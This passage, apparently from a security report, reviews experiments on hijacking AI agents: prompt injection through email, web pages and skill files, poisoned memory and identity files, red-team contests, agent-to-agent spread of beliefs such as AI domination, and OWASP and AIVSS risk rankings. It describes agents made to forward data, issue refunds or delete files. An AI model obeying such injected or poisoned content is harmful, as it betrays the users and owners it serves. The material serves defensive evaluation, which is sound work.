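| Mixed | 84.30% | 89.25% | 94.50% | 73.50% |

Attacks through every entry point succeeded at least some of the time, which supports treating the entry points as distinct. Their ranking is much less certain because success rates varied by model. Memory attacks had a very low average success rate, but against LLaMA3.1-8B they succeeded four times as often as attacks through tool outputs. The planning attack succeeded every time against GPT-4o but only 8% of the time against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

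The attackers also had unequal powers. The planning attacker could edit the developer's instructions and the user's request, while the memory attacker couldn't see the database's internal workings. Someone who emails a forged invoice can't access the developer's instructions, so the 42% average for planning would be a poor guide to that person's chances.

Some attack success rates are low because the model is incompetent. Attacks on Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average success rate, 19%, but the model completed none of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. A model that can't use its own tools reliably will often fail to use the attacker's as well.

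### Storing a false memory and acting on it

A test by Microsoft shows one way memory attacks fail. Its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, from April 2025, describes an email assistant running on GPT-4o that could answer a message, ignore it or notify the user. A hostile email got the assistant to remember an instruction to forward messages about the company's code to an outsider. The testers then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which concerned the code and needed an answer.

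The assistant forwarded four of the ten emails and answered the other six without checking its memory. The testers then changed its standing instructions so that it searched its memory before every reply, and the attack's success rate rose to more than 80% with the same model and kind of attack. The danger of a false memory therefore depends partly on how the agent plans its work, and a developer might make this same change to improve the assistant. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

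Only four of the ten attacks succeeded, and with so small a sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 17% to 69%. The revised instructions also told the assistant to save useful new information, so the testers changed more than its reading habits. But they had seen why the other six attacks failed, which makes their explanation more convincing than it would be from the numbers alone.

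A memory attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false content, retrieves it later and acts on it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) measured storage and action separately, using an attack called GhostWriter on several memory designs. The agents stored the hostile content in 98% of cases on average, but acted on it in about 60%. For one design, ExpeL, the share that led to action ranged from 28% to 63%, depending on the model. Agent Security Bench's 7.92% success rate for memory attacks could therefore reflect failure at any of these stages. Microsoft recommended outside validation of every memory update, which would act at the storage stage, where GhostWriter almost always succeeded.

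### Entry points in agents from 2026

Wang, Tu and colleagues came closer to a component-by-component experiment in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026). They used a live OpenClaw agent with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the files on a computer. Their twelve scenarios included unauthorised refunds, leaks of private data and deleted files. They tested four models on 88 cases each and averaged the results over five runs. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

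The researchers poisoned one of three kinds of stored content at a time and compared the results with the same scenarios without poisoning. The three kinds were the agent's memory; its identity files, which describe its character, owner and rules; and its skills, which are packages of instructions and programs that let the agent do new jobs. (OWASP uses "identity" differently, for accounts and credentials.)

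| Poisoned content | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | 74.4% | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity files | 64.3% | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 68.3% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Memory was the least effective entry point in Agent Security Bench but the most effective in the OpenClaw experiment. The memory components in the two experiments work differently. In Microsoft's test, the attack failed when the agent didn't check its memory. That can't happen with OpenClaw, which loads its whole memory file at the start of every session. Security researchers also wrote the OpenClaw attacks by hand to look plausible in that particular agent. The difference in results therefore doesn't mean that newer models are easier to deceive.

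Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, compared routes into the agent instead of kinds of stored content. They put hostile content in a skill file, an email from a trusted sender or a web page, but only one at a time. Their 120 cases covered five lines of work, including finance and law. In each case, the agent did ordinary work for dozens of turns before it encountered the attack. They ran every case three times and took the majority result, for a reported total of 2,520 runs.

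On OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded in 75.5% of cases through skill files, 60.5% through email and 43.0% through web pages, averaged over five models. The order was the same for every model. Wei and colleagues attribute this order to trust, since agents treat skill files as operating procedures and web pages as outside material. However, they refined the attacks for each route separately, so the skill attacks may simply have been better. Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught or accepted an attack placed in a web page also depended on how the attacker phrased it.

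The order of the attack routes also changed with the agent framework, the software around the model. With Sonnet 4.6 on a framework called Nanobot, email succeeded in 62.5% of cases and skill files in 50.0%, and on a third framework the two routes tied. The evidence for this change is weak because the samples appear to be small. The percentages for these two frameworks are impossible with 40 cases per route, the number on OpenClaw, but they fit 24. With 24 cases, the reversal on Nanobot would be a difference of 15 successes to 12.

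*ClawGuard* (2026) found that attacks through web pages and local files were largely ineffective against models with strong safety training, while attacks through skills and MCP still worked well. In *ClawSafety*, however, web attacks succeeded in 60% of cases against GPT-5.1. Both studies found skills more dangerous than web pages, but their results differ on how dangerous web pages are, so a company shouldn't copy either study's percentages into its own risk assessment.

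### Defences at one component

A component index would be most useful if attacks were best stopped at the component where they entered. To test this on Sonnet 4.5, Wang and colleagues added a defence to each kind of stored content in turn.

| Defence | Memory attacks | Identity-file attacks | Skill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in memory | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
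| Safety rules in identity files | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Security skill with a checklist | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The best defence against a poisoned memory was a skill, because it made the agent go through a checklist before any action, whatever had prompted it. The same skill did much less against hostile skills, which can contain programs that run without the model reviewing them and so bypass the checklist. The entry point therefore matters for defence, but the attacked component would often be the wrong place for a team's only safeguard.

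Wang and colleagues also told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files. Averaged over the four models, the share of hostile changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to about 6%, so the measure worked mainly by stopping the agents from learning, which an experiment that counted only attacks would have missed.

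Results for defences also depend on which attacks the researchers try. *ClawGuard* reports that its own defence, which checks an agent's behaviour as it runs, eliminated the remaining successful attacks on Sonnet 4.6. This is a good result, but the set of attacks was fixed, and a real attacker could study the defence and write new ones.

### The attacker's effort and the harm achieved

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from January 2025, shows how much new attacks can change a test result. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces where the agent does a legitimate task and encounters hostile instructions in the data it reads. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The team then worked with the UK AI Security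 Institute to develop attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks it hadn't used during development. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model and through the same entry point, so the difference came from the attackers' effort.

Repeating attacks also raised their success rate. Across five harmful tasks that NIST chose, the average success rate was 57%. When the team tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average stopped at 80% because some attacks rarely or never worked, however often the team tried them. Repetition matters most for attacks that work only some of the time. An attack with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25.

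The five tasks also differed greatly in the damage they would do. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was copying a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The other three were running a malicious program, passing on a login code, and sending tailored phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet that day. NIST recommends reporting the success rate for each task, because an average gives the harmless email as much weight as the ransom. For example, if one attack sends a harmless email 90% of the time and another empties a bank account 10% of the time, the average is 50%, which is far from either rate.

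NIST in effect advises sorting the results of a component test by harm. All five tasks use the same entry point, and the results differ by what the attacker achieves. In *ClawSafety*, Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the relevant cases but never forwarded login credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did both in at least 60% of cases. Reporting only Sonnet's overall rate of 40% would hide that it avoided those two harms entirely, which is its most useful strength.

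But researchers may define the same harm differently. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), 102 of 205 attacks on a variant called AutoClaw succeeded. Attempts to gather information about the system succeeded in 13 of 14 cases, but attempts to send data out succeeded in only 2 of 15. Leaking data was the easiest harm to cause in *ClawSafety* but one of the hardest in the AutoClaw tests. One reason may be that *ClawSafety* counted a leak if the secret appeared in an email draft, while the AutoClaw tests included more technical ways of getting data past network defences.

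The largest experiment used no fixed list of attacks. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. More capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was much less common. A company that tests its agent only with attacks developed on a less robust model may therefore overestimate the agent's security.

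### Attacks that cross components

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) traces an attack in which an agent saved a harmful command as a maintenance rule, retrieved it in a later session and used a tool to delete its own working files. The researchers labelled the first half memory poisoning (ASI06 in OWASP's Top 10) and the second half tool misuse (ASI02). Testing only the memory could count the saved command as a successful attack before the agent had deleted anything, while testing only the tool would reveal the deletion but not how the command had arrived.

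Some researchers now design experiments that attack one component and measure the effect on another. *MemMorph* (2026) plants records in an agent's memory and measures how often the agent then picks a risky tool, using ten models. The result therefore belongs under both memory and tools.

Even in a controlled experiment, it can be hard to tell which path an attack took. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested attacks in which one model wrote to a shared memory store and another read from it. With GPT-5.1 writing and GPT-4o reading, the attack succeeded in half of 80 trials, which seemed to show that it had passed through memory. But because of a software fault, the first model had saved only the name of the hostile rule, not its text, and the original hostile document was still in the collection that both models could search. The paper concludes that the second model probably found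 the document there, and does not claim any transfer through memory. To show that memory carried an attack, researchers have to remove every other copy of the hostile text before the second model starts.

Microsoft drew a similar lesson from a year of testing deployed agents. In several tests, an outside input led to stolen data or access to other systems with no human action beyond starting the agent. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on the agent first revealing how it worked, often just because a tester asked. Microsoft argues that tests of the model alone won't uncover such chains of events and that testers need to follow complete tasks through the whole system. It gives no success rates for these or its other findings.

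### Spread from agent to agent

Attack paths are longest when one agent infects another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied six coding agents that shared a project and could message each other. They gave one agent a belief and the goal of spreading it, and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as infected only if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file by the end.

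Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread widely. The belief that AI systems should dominate people also spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Few other agents adopted a belief when the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who would have had to pass it on. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, which fits their results. However, NIST's experience suggests that a determined attacker might find a message that gets past the warning.

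*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) studies an attack that spreads between AI assistants through the ordinary files their users exchange. The assistants never message each other. One assistant reads a poisoned report and saves the attacker's goal in its memory, then copies the attack into the next document it writes, which a colleague's assistant reads. The researchers built 36 simulated workplaces and private settings with 3 to 12 assistants each. They ran each setting twice with each of four models, starting with a single poisoned file. All the assistants used OpenClaw with its default memory.

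In the table, a hop is one step in the chain of infection, and the original file infecting an assistant is the first.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

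Testing only one assistant would have shown GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 to be about equally vulnerable, but by the fourth hop, attack chains were nearly twice as likely to have survived with Kimi. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the attack reached 60 to 80% of the assistants even with Luna.

The main limit on the spread was how often assistants read infected files. Assistants that read one adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. Clearing one assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because infected files stay in circulation. Checking the most widely shared files would probably be more effective, since the most infectious fifth of infected assistants caused 69% of the transmissions.

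These results depend on conditions that favor the attacker. In the main experiments, infected assistants sent each new file to a service the attacker ran, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack. A company that limits where its agents can send data would block this. The researchers also needed 4,002 test jobs to find an attack that spread reliably with Luna, and they stopped trying with Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They do not treat Grok as immune, because Luna had also looked resistant at a similar stage of the search.

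A team using OWASP's six questions could overlook how the file-borne attack spreads. The sixth question is whether the agent relies on other agents. Each user's assistant here works alone, so the team would answer no and drop the three threats about groups of agents, even though an infection could still arrive from a colleague's assistant. The team would then have to find the danger under memory and tools, where nothing would prompt it to think about spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that would be easier to place because it moves by message, but it also needs another component, since it writes itself into a file of operating rules that the agent loads at the start of every session.

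### Success rates and real-world frequency

All these percentages measure how often the researchers' own attacks succeeded. To estimate its losses, a company would also need to know how often real attackers try each route. Suppose forgers send the furniture maker 200 hostile invoices a year and 2% of them work, while one attacker a year tries to poison the agent's memory, with a 60% chance of success. The company should expect four thefts a year through invoices and 0.6 through memory, although each memory attempt is thirty times as likely to succeed.

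*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers, counts 41 instances of memory poisoning, 24 of goal hijacking and 12 of tampering with messages between agents. These counts reflect what researchers studied, so they can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen in practice. None of the papers focused mainly on agents that work alone, for example, but attackers may still target them.

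## Expert votes and incident counts

The furniture maker could decide which threats to deal with first by asking people who attack and defend these systems for a living, or by counting past incidents. OWASP relied mainly on experts for its agent lists. In August 2026 it used both methods for its older Top 10 for language-model applications, and the results differed.

### How experts chose the agent risks

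OWASP (2025) presents the Top 10 for Agentic Applications as the result of more than a year of research and review. The more than 100 contributors included security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. An Expert Review Board, whose members came from NIST, the European Commission, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, then evaluated the list. OWASP calls the guidance "data-driven" in its announcement but mentions no vote and no rule for ranking the risks, so readers can't tell how strongly contributors favoured goal hijack over tool misuse for first place.

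Consulting practitioners makes sense in a new field because they see failures that their clients never publish. But many contributors also sell protection. The security company HUMAN promoted its own product for governing agents in its statement of support, and the wider project accepts sponsorship from security companies. None of this shows that anyone distorted the ranking, but vendors know most about the attacks their products stop, and no vendor sells a product to protect the supplier whose payment was misdirected.

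The closest thing to a published vote on agent risks comes from a separate OWASP project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to rank the project's ten core risks for agents. They ranked access control violations highest, closely followed by unsafe connections to critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. Untraceability and cascading failures ranked lowest on average. Some contributors' explanations suggest that they saw these two as consequences of earlier failures rather than as harmless.

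The highest and lowest averages were only 31% of the scale apart, which OWASP takes as support for treating the risks as tightly connected. Disagreement among the experts could also produce close averages. If half of them give a risk 10 out of 10 and the other half give it 1, the average is 5.5, the same as if half had given it 5 and half 6. The published summary includes neither the number of respondents nor the spread of their answers, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

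The survey also does not independently confirm the Top 10. According to OWASP, the Top 10 derives from the AIVSS categories, and the two projects share contributors.

### Votes checked against 6,639 records

OWASP (2026) dates the new Top 10 for language-model applications to 3 August 2026 and credits hundreds of experts and "thousands" of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's article that quotes the document directly, and Cyber Security News both report that OWASP's team collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The other 1,075 records, about 14%, were not used in the ranking.

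The records came from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers, programs that read and sorted each record. He said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

The vote still counted for about three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. Invicti explains the weighting as caution, since one year of data shouldn't outweigh the judgment of hundreds of people who work with these systems daily. The table shows how the entries moved.

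| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
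| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

Unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that run up a victim's computing costs, climbed one place more than excessive agency, although Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list.

OWASP also held a new vote and redefined several entries, so the incident data did not cause all of these changes. Unbounded consumption used to be mainly about making a service unavailable, but now centres on attackers who spend almost nothing to trigger very expensive computation. Hidden context exposure used to cover only leaks of the developer's instructions, and now includes tool descriptions and retrieved documents. Improper output handling fell five places even though its scope grew. Measuring the effect of the incidents would require comparing the final ranking with one based on the 2026 votes alone.

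Expert votes and incident counts both point to excessive agency as a risk. In OWASP's September announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says the two agree most clearly there, and he advises companies to limit what an agent can reach if it is fooled. Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It is still the best-supported finding for anyone building an agent, because the two sources are prone to different errors and would both have to be wrong in the same direction.

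### How the weights can decide the order

The choice of weights matters most when votes and incidents rank risks differently. In a hypothetical example, risk A scores 1.0 on votes and 0.1 on incidents, while risk B scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of votes and incidents | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775 | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675 | A |
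| 50% and 50% | 0.50 × 1.0 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.55 | 0.50 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.75 | B |

The order changes when the weight on expert votes falls below two-thirds, so a reader who trusts experts slightly less than OWASP does would rank B first, even if they accept every vote and incident. The correct weight can't be calculated because it depends on how much one trusts each source. OWASP could help readers by publishing the ranking at several weights to show which positions are stable.

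### Prompt injection and the defence effect

Prompt injection resembles risk A. Practitioners voted it first, but according to Invicti it would have dropped out of the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. The document attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which security teams know about prompt injection and work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach the public databases.

Good defences may well explain part of the low incident count, just as a town with good flood barriers has few floods but still needs the barriers. But a low count is equally consistent with a minor risk, and a project that accepts this explanation for one entry could use it to keep any entry it favours, regardless of the data. If defences do explain the low count, incidents should be more common in applications that lack them, and the logs of protected applications should show many blocked attempts. Both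 predictions can be tested.

Invicti goes further and says the low count means the defences are working. That is hard to reconcile with NIST's public contest, in which attackers hijacked agents on all 13 models at least once. The count may be low because few criminals have tried these attacks yet, or because victims don't notice them.

Labelling could also lower the count of prompt injections, because a record often describes the flaw in a particular product or the damage that followed rather than the technique used. Suppose that 100 records describe stolen data, and that 40 of the thefts began with a prompt injection. If each record gets only one label, based on the outcome, all 100 count as information disclosure and none as prompt injection. If OWASP's classifiers worked this way, its incident data would understate prompt injection regardless of how good the defences were.

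### Misinformation and the choice of databases

Misinformation resembles risk B. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranks near the top by incidents, a gap Invicti describes as the widest on the list. When a model's output goes straight into a tool call, a false answer leads to a wrong action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. No attacker is involved, which may be why security practitioners gave the risk so few votes.

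However, misinformation may also rank high because of the databases used. A vulnerability database records flaws in products so that developers can fix them and users can update. A chatbot's false answer would not belong in it. An AI-harm database records damage, whatever caused it, and false answers are easy for journalists and users to notice. Misinformation's rank therefore depends on how many records come from each type of database.

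Suppose a dataset combines 6,000 records from vulnerability databases, 60 of them about misinformation, with 600 records from a harm database, 300 of them about misinformation. Misinformation then accounts for 360 of the 6,600 records, or 5.5%. If the harm database had twice as many records in the same proportions, misinformation would account for 660 of 7,200, or 9.2%, even though AI systems had not become less accurate.

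"Incident" is also an awkward word for the total, given the two kinds of record. A vulnerability database may include a connector flaw that a researcher reported privately and the vendor fixed before anyone exploited it. A theft from the furniture maker, however, could be missing from both kinds of database. It may not involve a flaw in any one product that a vulnerability database could list, and the company has little reason to tell the public that it paid a forger.

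The data are therefore better evidence that experts have overlooked something than that a risk is small. Hundreds of misinformation reports would be evidence of a real problem, even if the exact share means little. A small number of reports proves much less, because many failures never reach either kind of database.

OWASP has not published a comparable test of its agent Top 10. That list would be harder to test because an incident record would have to include what was in the agent's memory, which tools it called and whose authority it used. Few public reports include these details.

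### Advisory counts for 53 agent projects

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* (version 2.01, June 2026) comes closer to counting failures in agents. Help Net Security reports that the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the new one lists flaws, vendor notices and reported breaches for nearly every category of agent risk. The survey behind it tracks 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents.

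Five projects had the most security advisories, the notices that developers publish about flaws in their software:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

The advisory counts are weaker evidence of coding agents' dominance than Help Net Security suggests in its article, which presents these agents as the centre of the problem. Of the 118 advisories in the table, nearly half belong to n8n, a workflow automation platform. The two coding agents, Claude Code and Roo-Code, account for 33, or 28%, which is below coding agents' 53% share of the projects tracked.

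Advisory counts are also a poor measure of how dangerous a product is. A popular project attracts more researchers, and conscientious maintainers publish flaws that others would fix quietly. If one agent has 50 advisories and a million users, and another has 10 advisories and 20,000 users, the second has fewer advisories but ten times as many per user. Neither the total nor the per-user rate shows how serious the flaws were or whether anybody exploited them.

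Incident counts also depend on which register is used. Cyber Security News reports that Cline, another coding agent, has 11 published CVEs, which are entries in the main public register of software flaws. Roo-Code has the same number of advisories, yet Cline isn't among the five. Counts also go out of date quickly, because seven of the projects release updates at least daily, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. By the time a security team reads an advisory, the version it describes may be dozens of releases old.

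The survey is more useful for deciding where to look. The five fastest-growing tools are all coding agents, which run commands on developers' machines, and a company that uses one can expect it to change often. The company needs a process for reviewing those updates whether the tool has 22 advisories or none.

### Six risks with a shared cause

The same report maps prompt injection to six of the ten agent risks, meaning that an injection could play a part in each of them. This is compatible with the August finding that prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten on incidents alone, because the incident ranking counts how often the classifiers chose it as a label. Neither result measures the share of agent failures that began with an injection.

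The mapping shows that the ten risks can't be independent. Two risks are independent if one occurring doesn't change the chance of the other. Suppose each of the ten has a 10% chance of occurring in a given year. If they were all independent, the chance of six particular risks occurring in the same year would be 0.1^6, or one in a million. If one successful injection always triggered all six, that chance would be 10%. Real agents are somewhere between these extremes, but an insurer that assumed the ten risks were independent could badly underestimate its losses in its worst year.

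Shared causes also affect how a team should count its defences. A company with one filter for hostile text might list it as a defence against six separate risks and think it is well protected. But a single message that gets past the filter exposes the company to all six. A second barrier that works differently would make the company safer.

The AIVSS project found a similar overlap when it compared its categories with the Top 10, which shares many of its contributors but divides the field differently. OWASP linked each of the ten entries to three AIVSS risks, one primary and two secondary. Access control violation is linked to five entries, including insecure communication between agents and misplaced human trust. AIVSS has no separate category for rogue agents because the project attributes them to failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement.

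The headings are still useful because an agent's memory and tools need different controls, even when their problems have the same cause. But the number of headings isn't a count of separate dangers, so a team that has covered six of the ten shouldn't conclude that it has dealt with 60% of its risk.

### Scoring severity with AIVSS

Ranked lists put risks in the same order for every company, although tool misuse is much less dangerous in an agent that can only read a calendar than in one that can move money. AIVSS lets a team score a specific weakness in a specific agent. Huang (2026) announced the current version, v0.8, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

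The calculation starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's standard scale for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. AIVSS then adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities and multiplies the result by a factor for the defences in place:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

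The factor sum adds up the assessor's scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten characteristics of the agent: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, links to other agents and the ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

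In OWASP's example for memory, a disgruntled employee poisons the document store of a company's public-relations agent, which then leaks internal information. The attack has a CVSS score of 5.8, since it needs an insider with high privileges. The ten factors add up to 7.5, a demonstration exists and there are no effective defences, so the uplift is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06. This gives an AIVSS score of 8.86, which rounds to 8.9 and raises the flaw's rating from medium to high, 0.1 points below critical.

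The table gives the results for all ten of OWASP's examples, next to the position of each risk in the December survey.

| Risk | CVSS | AIVSS | Position in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 9.7 | Highest |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | Low |
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 | Middle |
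| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 9.2 | Near the top |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 9.7 | Middle |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 8.3 | Low |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 7.1 | Near the top |

Contributors placed goal manipulation near the top, yet its example has the lowest score. The two are consistent because each score applies to only one scenario, and in this one an online assistant merely gives inaccurate answers. The table therefore doesn't rank the ten risks.

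The scores also depend heavily on small judgements. In the memory example, the assessor rated unpredictability at 0.5. A rating of 1 would raise the score to 9.1 and the severity from high to critical. OWASP identifies lasting memory, context and opacity as the factors that matter most for memory attacks, but the formula gives all ten factors the same weight. Because the ratings are so coarse, OWASP is right to warn users not to average scores or compare decimals within a severity band.

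Evidence of real attacks barely changes the score. The poisoned document store scores 8.9 because the attack has been demonstrated. It would score 7.4 without a demonstration and 9.0 if criminals began using it. OWASP defends the small gap between demonstration and real attack by arguing that anyone can copy an exploit written in ordinary language. That is a fair argument about how quickly attackers could act, but a company can't tell from the score whether any attacks have happened.

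Claims about defences, by contrast, make a large difference. Strong defences multiply the whole score by 0.67, so a weakness with strong defences can score at most 6.7 out of 10, which counts as medium. OWASP requires proof that such defences work under real conditions and calls the 0.67 provisional, to be adjusted as companies report results. Until then, a team that overrates its own defences can turn any critical finding into a medium one.

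AIVSS also measures damage mainly to systems. In the example for critical systems, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply. The underlying CVSS score includes a high impact on the treatment system and none on anything beyond it, so the number of households without water doesn't enter the calculation. The final score is 9.2, below the 9.7 for an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. Both scores are critical, and OWASP would treat the two cases as equally urgent.

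## Use of the catalogues in threat models, controls and audits

After a team has ranked and scored its threats, it still has to look for them in its own agent, choose controls and often persuade a customer or auditor that those controls are adequate. Component catalogues are now used in all three tasks.

### MAESTRO applied to a network-monitoring agent

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's seven-layer method, to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. The agent captures packets, the small units of data sent across a network, and measures delays and traffic. It looks for signs of attack and uses a language model to explain them and suggest a response. Staff follow its work on a live dashboard and can override its decisions. The agent also keeps a history file of past attacks, which one of its modules uses to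 decide how long to capture traffic after an alert.

The researchers assigned each part of the agent to a layer, for example the language model to layer 1 and the dashboard and logs to layer 5. They then listed ten threats and rated each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability (how easily an attacker could carry out the threat). Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk score between 1 and 27.

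They gave the main layer of each threat twice, once when they mapped threats to layers and again in the matrix of risk scores.

| Threat | Layer in the mapping | Layer in the risk matrix | Likelihood × impact × exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 4 | 4 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Manipulation of the model's step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 1 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| Exploitation of planning | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
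| Multi-agent exploitation | 7 | 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Instruction manipulation | 7 | 3 | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 1 | 3 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |
| Harmful use of critical systems | 4 | 4 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |
| Supply chain compromise | 6 | 2 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |
| Goal manipulation | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 |
| Knowledge base poisoning | 2 | 2 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 |

Four of the ten threats change layers between the two lists. Memory manipulation moves from the foundation model to the agent framework, which could send the problem to a different supplier. The other six threats stay in the same layer, which is 60% agreement. Chance alone would produce 18%, given how often each list uses each layer. If two analysts had drawn up the lists independently, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be (0.60 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what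 chance would produce. The same three people wrote both lists, so the figure doesn't measure agreement between raters, and ten threats are too few for a precise estimate. But separate teams may well place the same threats differently, since one team did so within a single paper.

The scores are also sensitive to small changes in judgement. Knowledge base poisoning, which means planting false information in the sources the agent looks up, shares last place with a score of 9. Raising its exploitability from low to medium would double the score and put it level with the threats in second place. The researchers use a score of 9, from the same three ratings, as an example of a high priority, although it is the lowest score in their matrix.

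### The two tests

Zambare and colleagues tested two of the ten threats. To test resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets a second, in five rounds. The dashboard normally updated every seven or eight seconds, but under this load the interval grew to more than 13 seconds. Elsewhere they write that the interval grew about 13 times, which would mean over a minute and a half. The 13-second figure is much more plausible, because their printed console output includes updates about 12 seconds apart.

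Operators who rely on the dashboard would see an attack later than usual. But heavy traffic can slow ordinary monitoring software too, and the researchers did not test any for comparison. The test therefore can't show how much of the delay came from the language model or the design of the agent.

In the other test, the researchers added 20 false records of severe attacks to the history file. With genuine records or no records, the agent chose a reasonable capture time, such as 34 seconds. With the false records, it concluded that the network was under serious threat and captured traffic for much longer. The resulting large file slowed detection and used up processing power and memory.

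This is the more useful result because false data in one layer overloaded another. It also suggests a simple safeguard. If ordinary code limited the length of a capture, the agent couldn't exceed that limit, whatever its history file contained. The researchers recommend isolating memory, checking plans before the agent acts on them and responding to anomalies in real time, but they didn't repeat the tests with these defences.

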